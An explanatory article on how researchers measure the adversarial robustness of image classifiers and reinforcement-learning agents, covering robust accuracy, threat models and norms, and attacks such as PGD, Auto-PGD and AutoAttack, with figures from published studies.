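# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents

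## What a robustness evaluation measures

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps working when somebody deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers mostly measure it on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, and reinforcement-learning agents, which play games or steer machines by choosing one action after another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, puts the literature at more than 3,000 papers, but much of that work has not held up. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones. Researchers therefore put much of their effort into the measurement itself.

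### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel). Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, until the right class usually scores highest on a large set of labelled pictures.

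An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make a model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that a network labels "panda" and an altered copy that it labels as something else, though the two look identical to a person.

Spam filters had this problem by 2004, according to NIST. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began the work on deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For a given image and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, a network labeled a range of altered photographs "ostrich".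 Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method in 2013.

Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than changes chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. When they added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Chosen changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to 0%. Many of the images altered this way also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data.

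*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds the results. If each pixel with a positive weight rises by a small amount ε and each pixel with a negative weight falls by ε, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. In an invented example with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and changes of 0.1, the sum grows by 3.92. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14, or 28 times smaller. This gap widens as the number of pixels increases.

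Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to develop a single-step attack that takes little computation. It changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph, without changing any pixel value by more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, with a much larger limit on pixel changes, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Linearity may well not be the full explanation. NIST gives another possible explanation, that networks rely on features of the data that do not match human perception.

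### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. The word "allowed" matters a great deal: the evaluator first has to fix a set Δ of permitted changes, usually everything below a certain size, and keep it small enough that the correct label stays correct. For N test images,

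$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c} f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\Big]$$

Here x_i is an image, y_i its correct label, and f_c the score for class c. The bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker picks a new perturbation for each image, and one harmful change among billions of harmless ones is enough to score the image as zero. A test with random noise averages over changes, which is why accuracy on the MNIST digits could be 51% under noise and 0% under attack. Setting δ to zero turns the formula into clean accuracy. Since the attacker is always allowed to leave the image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

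### Why nobody can normally compute the worst case

Testing every possible change to an image is infeasible. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image can change by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels in either direction, each number has 17 possible values, which gives about 10^3780 possible images.

Algebra works better than enumeration, but only up to a point. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If you know which units pass their input through and which output zero, the whole network is linear and the worst case is easy to find. But n units have 2^n possible combinations of these two states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of such a network is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the worst-case running time manageable as networks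 grow. The networks they checked, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLU units each, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Solvers can rule out most of these combinations without visiting them, so they do better in practice than the theory suggests. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact solver on an image network of 107,496 units, and it hit its time limit on only 0.31% of the test images. However, that network was trained with a method designed to make proofs easier, and it labelled just 27% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues judged that exact methods do not scale to large enough models. Size is still the obstacle, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out to compare the scalability and speed of current tools in *The 7th International Verification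 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### An upper bound from attacks, a lower bound from proofs

Evaluators therefore put upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it succeeds, it shows that the network is not robust on that image, because anyone can feed the altered image to the network and confirm the error. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search was too weak to find one. The share of images that survive all the attacks run is the empirical robust accuracy, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

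Proof-based evaluation, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. A verifier tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer for an image, but an image may be safe even when the proof fails. Certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and proved safe, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Take 100 test images and sort them by what the evaluator has learned:

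| What the evaluator knows | Images |
|---|---|
| The classifier is wrong before anyone alters the image | 10 |
| Correct when clean, but an attack finds an adversarial example | 30 |
| Survives every attack, with no proof of safety | 20 |
| Survives every attack, and a proof covers every allowed change | 40 |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%. The attack did not break the 20 images in the third row, but the verifier did not certify them either, so the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A stronger attack can only lower the 60% figure, and a better verifier can only raise the 40% figure. If an attack breaks one of the 40 certified images, there is a bug in the attack or the verifier.

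Tjeng and colleagues published cases where both bounds are known. One of their MNIST networks had a clean accuracy of 98.11%. A strong standard attack reduced this to 95.89%, and the best earlier proof method guaranteed 94.18%. Their exact solver, which settled every image, found that the true figure was 95.62%, so the attack had missed adversarial examples for only 27 of the 10,000 digits. The gap between the bounds was much wider for another network. The attack reduced its accuracy to 88.49%. The solver found enough further adversarial examples to lower the upper bound to 85.64%, but it ran out of time on so many of the other images that it could guarantee only 69.19%. This second network had 500 units and the first had 4,804, so size alone does not determine how wide the gap is.

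The upper bound can also be far above the true robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used gradient-free search methods as attacks and cut the accuracy of several recently published defences to near zero. They point out that an attack measures only a stand-in for the true worst case, and that a developer who optimises against the stand-in may end up with a model that resists that attack without being robust. Lower bounds cannot overstate robustness, but they are often too low to be useful, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind. For that reason, Croce and colleagues rank classifiers by upper bounds alone.

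### Adversarial training

The defence that most later chapters of this story run through is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation,

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

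where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the output is. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the images that the attack produced, and the two alternate for the whole of training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy, where ordinary training of their wide network gave 95.2%. Under attack the trained network scored 56.1% against a one-step method and 45.8% against a 20-step one, with the same limit on the perturbation: two upper bounds on one number, of which the lower is the more informative. These are the team's own figures from 2017. NIST still lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have held up, and names its costs as lower clean accuracy and a good deal of extra computation.

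### Agents

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent's environment is in some state, such as the true position and speed of a car. The agent receives an observation of that state, such as a camera image or a GPS reading, and its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, picks an action. The agent then receives a reward, the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return. Theoretical work usually shrinks later rewards by a constant factor per step. Evaluators run many episodes and report the average return, which plays the same role as accuracy does for classifiers.

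A classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next image, but an agent's action changes the state and therefore everything it observes afterwards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car that plans its route from a slightly false GPS position and drives into a wall. If an episode takes 200 steps, any wrong action ends it, and the agent errs independently on 1% of steps, the agent completes only about 13% of its episodes, while a classifier with the same error rate is 99% accurate. Many other wrong actions are harmless because the agent can often correct them a moment later. Return is therefore a better measure of an agent's robustness than the number of wrong actions.

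For reinforcement-learning agents, robustness also means performance in the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary for a policy as the one that pushes its expected return as low as possible. Any weaker adversary leaves the expected return at or above that minimum, so an attack again gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. A high ordinary return doesn't show that a policy will do well in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing once an adversary swaps its observations, while an agent that acts at random is unaffected and still collects some reward.

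Adversarial training carries over less well to agents. Zhang and colleagues found that in most environments, simply adding attacked observations to the training data either made training unstable and the agent worse, or gave little protection against strong attacks. They report that an earlier attempt of this kind in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

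### The usual test beds

Most published numbers come from four places:

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", small enough for expensive attacks.
- ImageNet: over a million larger photographs, in the usual version with 1,000 classes.
- Atari games: old console games such as Pong, in which the agent observes the screen and chooses from a short list of joystick moves.
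- MuJoCo control tasks: simulated robots in a physics engine, where the agent typically observes joint positions and speeds and sets continuous forces.

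## Choosing which perturbations the attacker may use

Robust accuracy is defined only for a given threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and which errors count. On the same test images, one ImageNet classifier has a robust accuracy of 36% under one common threat model and 4% under another.

### Norms and budgets

Most threat models limit the size of the perturbation δ, and a norm is the rule for measuring that size. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the three usual norms are

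$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every value in the image slightly. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With a limit on either of these, the attacker can spread the change across the image or concentrate most of it in a few pixels. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed.

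Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, and ImageNet classifiers at 4/255 in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels. These settings are conventions that Croce and colleagues adopted from earlier papers for RobustBench. They assumed that no change within the budget alters an image's true label, though this may not hold for some images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with making 8/255 the CIFAR-10 standard. Their network later became one of two on which researchers routinely tested new attacks. That budget probably lasted because researchers had to use it to compare their results with earlier ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) points out that changes larger than the usual 4/255 might still be imperceptible on ImageNet.

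Accuracy falls quickly as the attacker's budget grows, so a robust accuracy means little unless the budget is reported with it. Singh and colleagues trained a large network at a budget of 4/255. It labelled 75.9% of unaltered images correctly, but under attack its accuracy was 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

### Converting one norm into another

If each of n values changes by ε, the whole change has ℓ2 length ε√n. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. The ImageNet budget is half as large in ℓ∞, yet it allows a change 3.5 times as long in ℓ2.

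On CIFAR-10, 1.74 is also about 3.5 times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, however, so this ratio doesn't make the ℓ∞ test strictly harder. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Spread evenly over the picture, the same budget changes each value by only about 2.3 brightness levels, less than the ℓ∞ limit allows.

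Robustness under one norm implies some robustness under another. A classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 must also withstand every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255. The reverse guarantee is very weak, since withstanding every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 implies safety only from ℓ2 changes up to 0.031. Ranking a classifier with 70% robust accuracy in ℓ2 against one with 60% in ℓ∞ therefore requires running both tests on both classifiers.

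Image size complicates comparisons within one norm too. At a fixed ℓ∞ budget, a larger image gives the attacker more values to change, but it may also help the classifier. When Singh and colleagues enlarged the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side, their large network's robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. At 8/255, going up to 320 pixels lowered it from 30.4% to 27.9%. To keep the ℓ2 budget per pixel constant, an evaluator has to raise ε in proportion to the side length. Singh and colleagues found only marginal gains from larger images under that scaling.

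### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without them, either by submitting inputs and reading the outputs, often with a limit on the number of queries, or by building the attack on a substitute model and hoping that it transfers.

Robust accuracy depends on whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. The attacker's access to the model only affects how likely the attacker is to find them. White-box testing, which Croce and colleagues adopt, therefore usually gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. A black-box result describes one kind of attacker and can make a fragile model look safe.

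Researchers disagree about how much secrecy protects a model. Lord and colleagues, in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, used one ImageNet network as a substitute to attack another and succeeded on 99.9% of images, with a median of six queries. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, ran attacks directly on commercial cloud services instead of local copies of models. The attacks were less effective than the published figures, which often exceed 95% success with under 1,000 queries. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency.

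The evaluator also decides which errors count. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong label. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so accuracy under the best untargeted attack is never higher than accuracy under the best targeted attack. Robust accuracy counts any error, so figures from targeted attacks tend to overstate it.

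### Training for one norm and testing under another

Adversarial training also needs a threat model, because the training loop has to generate its examples within some limit. Singh and colleagues took networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and tested them in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. The ℓ2 budget was 2, and the ℓ1 budget was 75, enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white.

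| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute relations between them. ResNet-50 and ViT-S are one point apart on the ℓ∞ test but 23 points apart on the ℓ2 test. Among the large networks, ConvNeXt-B leads in ℓ∞, but ViT-B leads in both of the norms that neither network was trained for.

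A small design change can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues replaced the first layer of a smaller ConvNeXt, which cuts the image into patches, with a few ordinary convolutional layers (the "convolutional stem" in the table). Its ℓ∞ score barely changed, from 37.1% to 37.6%, while its ℓ2 score rose from 28.9% to 40.2% and its ℓ1 score from 8.8% to 18.6%. They don't know why. Judged by ℓ∞ alone, the two versions would have seemed almost equally robust. The obvious way to make a model robust in several norms is to train against all of them at once, but Singh and colleagues note that such a model performs worse in each norm than one trained for that norm alone.

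### Attacks the defender did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, went beyond norms on pixels. They adversarially trained 48 models on a 100-class part of ImageNet and proposed six attacks for testing only. One is an ℓ1 attack, and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG compression, add fog, add snow or overlay a striped noise pattern. The attacker optimises each distortion against the model. The optimised snow was lighter than random snowfall but did more damage.

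Kang and colleagues put such different attacks on one scale by dividing a model's accuracy, summed over six strengths of an attack, by the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained against the attack. An ordinary model averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Training against ℓ∞ changes of 4 brightness levels raised this to 42.3, so some robustness carries over. Increasing the training changes to 32 levels raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the six unforeseen attacks to 31.8. The best ℓ2 training reached an average of 50.7. A later version of the paper widened the suite to nineteen attacks outside the ℓp norms, eighteen of them new.

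Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 in *MultiRobustBench*, testing 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They also scored each model relative to one trained for the attack in question. The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. The second best, 65.44, came from a model trained against only ℓ2 changes of 0.5, with a million synthetic images as extra training data.

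However, average scores hide the attacks that models fail against. When Dai and colleagues scored each model on its worst attack, the best result was 3.30. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, that model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under that attack, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. A minimum over 180 attacks depends heavily on how extreme the evaluator made the strongest ones, so the 3.30 deserves less weight than the differences between types of attack. Attacks that move pixels around instead of recolouring them were the hardest to withstand, and no model scored above 38.48 against elastic warping. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score because of warping.

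### Do real attackers stay within a small norm?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers mostly don't have to limit themselves to small changes to a given image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need an imperceptible change, and found no compelling case. Subtlety can help an attacker, but one who fails with a subtle change can make a bigger one or start from a different picture. Yet in more than fifty defence papers, the attacker is given a random test image and may change it only slightly, as measured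 by an ℓp norm.

They add that ℓp norms are a poor measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left half and white on the right, and the boundary moves by one pixel. Few people would notice, but 96 values change by the full range. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, about 32 times the standard budget, and an ℓ2 norm of 9.8, about 20 times the standard budget.

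Most white-box attacks use gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incident involving adversarial examples in the public AI Incident Database. They also obtained some 9,000 samples that a security company's phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small subset of the rest used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

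This evidence can miss successful attacks. A detector is confident when an attack fools it completely, so the best attacks would never appear among its uncertain samples, and an incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede of their title's claim: "We cannot prove it (yet)." As recently as 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the objection for network intrusion detectors, whose features are much harder to alter freely than pixels.

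Defenders of the standard test reply that it sets a minimum. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) models an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change the defender trained against, plus others. Robust accuracy can't be higher against this larger set of changes than against the smaller one, so a model that fails at 8/255 also fails against anyone who can make those changes and bigger ones.

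The argument holds for the illegal streamer and the spammer, who control every pixel of the file they upload. It is weaker for people who can only put stickers on a sign in front of a camera, because they can't set pixel values one by one. The argument also only justifies counting a low score against a model. A higher score need not mean progress against broader attackers, as the ℓ∞ training at 32 levels showed. That training also cut clean accuracy from 86.7% to 70.8%. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign classifier is improved if it handles imperceptible changes better but ordinary signs worse.

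### Why no other measure has replaced the norms

An evaluation can limit the attacker's perturbations in many ways. Some limits restrict how far each pixel may move or how far colours may shift. Others restrict a distance between the original and perturbed images. Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce inside a trained network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than an ℓp norm does.

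Each of these alternatives is harder to use than a norm. An attacker who exceeds an ℓ∞ budget can simply clip each value back into range. Kang and colleagues found earlier attacks outside the norms hard to optimise, limited to a few datasets or dependent on fragile image generators. The budgets also lack an obvious unit, so to set comparable strengths for fog and warping, Kang and colleagues had to train models against each attack at a range of sizes. For perceptual limits, Gilmer and colleagues raise the further problem that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to.

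Compute is another obstacle. Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks to save time, and still found that their benchmark took too much compute for large networks or ImageNet. The desire for comparable results also favours the old norms. Croce and colleagues criticise one earlier benchmark for testing models under threat models they hadn't trained for, which a test of unforeseen attacks has to do. Their own leaderboards cover ℓ∞, ℓ2 and a set of ordinary image corruptions that involve no attacker.

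## Running an attack on an image classifier and setting its strength

After fixing a norm and a budget, the evaluator searches the allowed changes for one that makes the classifier misclassify the image. Most white-box attacks search with the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. A badly configured search makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

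### One step: the gradient-sign attack

The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network once to compute the loss, then backpropagates once to compute the gradient. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If a changed pixel value falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the attacker sets it to the nearest end of that range.

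For a linear classifier with two classes, this one step is the worst possible ℓ∞ change. Suppose an input has three values with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and the classifier gives the right label as long as the weighted sum, currently 0.7, stays above zero. Lowering the first value by ε, raising the second by ε and lowering the third by ε reduces the sum by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. The label flips at ε = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, and no smaller ℓ∞ change can flip it. For an ℓ2 attacker, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weights, √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29, so the smallest sufficient change has length 0.7/2.29 ≈ 0.31. This attacker changes the three values by about −0.27, +0.13 and −0.07, with the largest change where the weight is largest.

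Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. An attack with a perturbation budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

In a deep network, the gradient is reliable only near the current image. As the attack changes the image, ReLU units switch on and off, and a direction that raised the loss at first may later lower it. A one-step attack doesn't recompute the gradient along the way, which is why it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network less than the 20-step attack did.

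### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss. The attack actually climbs.) For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
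3. Clip every value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

In one formula, with Π for the clipping,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 100 and the budget is 8 levels. With a random start at 103 and steps of 2 levels, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is clipped to 108, the budget's upper limit. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come back down. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it is longer.

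Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, though isolated ones might exist. The conjecture was too optimistic for networks in general. All the runs maximized the same loss function, so the results couldn't show what an attacker would find by maximizing a different one.

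### Steps, step size and restarts

The number of steps is the setting that papers usually emphasize, but it is a poor guide to an attack's strength. An attack that starts from the original image and takes ten steps of half a brightness level can change a pixel value by at most five levels, so it can't use all of a budget of eight. Adding steps fixes this but soon stops helping. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps didn't lead to better results.

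A sensible check is to vary the number of steps. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), for example, runs PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and five random restarts. If accuracy is still falling between 50 and 100 steps, 50 was too few. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the attack may have found the worst case or may be stuck.

Step size matters because large steps overshoot and small ones settle on the nearest peak. Croce and Hein compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended networks. A step of ε/4 with momentum (carrying over part of the previous move) was most often the best of the fixed settings, but the best choice varied by network. On a few networks, the very large 2ε step worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences had made the gradients nearly useless, so that large jumps around the allowed region worked better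 than following the gradient uphill.

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it runs, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε and reviews the step size at checkpoints that get closer together, which in a 100-step run come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved there. After halving, the search resumes from the best point found. The attack therefore explores the allowed region early in the run and refines the best candidate later.

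Restarts repeat the attack from new random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. If each run has an independent 20% chance of breaking an image, five runs have a 67% chance. Restarts don't help if the loss gives no usable direction and every run is therefore certain to fail. When the gradients are good, using many restarts and steps can be effective. One defence paper that Croce and Hein checked had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. Its reported robust accuracy of 52.81% was the only figure that they couldn't lower.

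### Why the choice of loss matters more

The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The network computes the probabilities p from its scores z by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of them all. For an image with correct class y, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

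When the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every coefficient in the formula is tiny. If the right class leads every other class by 15 points, each of the others has a probability of at most about 3 × 10^-7. PGD still works with such small values because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change which one is highest, so the classifier gives every possible image the same label as before and its true robust accuracy is unchanged. But the lead is now 150 points and the other probabilities are below 10^-65. The smallest positive number in ordinary single-precision arithmetic is about 10^-45, so the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

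Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. PGD on cross-entropy barely reduced the network's accuracy. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, the same attack reduced its accuracy much further.

Margin-based losses work on the scores directly. The best known, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2017, is the highest wrong score minus the right score. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient doesn't fade as the network becomes more confident. It does still change with the scale of the scores, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They therefore divided the margin by another difference between scores. Writing z_(1) and z_(3) for the highest and third-highest scores, their difference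 of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 9 and 4, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the scores by 10 gives −30/80, which is the same loss.

The best fixed-step PGD reduced average accuracy over the 43 networks to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with Carlini and Wagner's loss. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% and 49.5% with the same two losses, and to 48.5% with DLR. Changing the loss lowered the average by four to five points, while changing the step-size rule lowered it by one or two. On individual networks, Carlini and Wagner's loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy is still worth running, since it was the strongest of Croce and Hein's losses on classifiers with a random component. This is probably because it keeps lowering the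 classifier's confidence in the right class after the label has flipped.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two versions of Auto-PGD and two older attacks, and fixed all the settings. Its parts are:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy:** one run of 100 steps, aiming for any wrong label.
- **Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss:** nine runs of 100 steps, each aiming for one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. An image counts as broken if any run succeeds. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets are all the wrong classes there are.
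- **FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack):** nine targeted runs of 100 steps that look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the right class and the target as flat and heads for it, much as in the three-weight example. It copes better than PGD with some defences that spoil the gradients.
- **Square Attack:** up to 5,000 queries without any gradients. It makes random changes in square patches of the image and keeps those that help.

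Auto-PGD was generally stronger when each run aimed at a single class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one network, they lowered the accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. MNIST was the exception, and Square Attack was stronger there than either version of Auto-PGD.

Running four such different attacks is useful because each of them sometimes fails badly. The next table gives Croce and Hein's results for Atzmon and colleagues' network and three other CIFAR-10 defences. Carmon and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training with extra data. Chan and colleagues (2020) tried to shape the network's gradients during training, and Xiao and colleagues (2020) used a network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 or very close to it.

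| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

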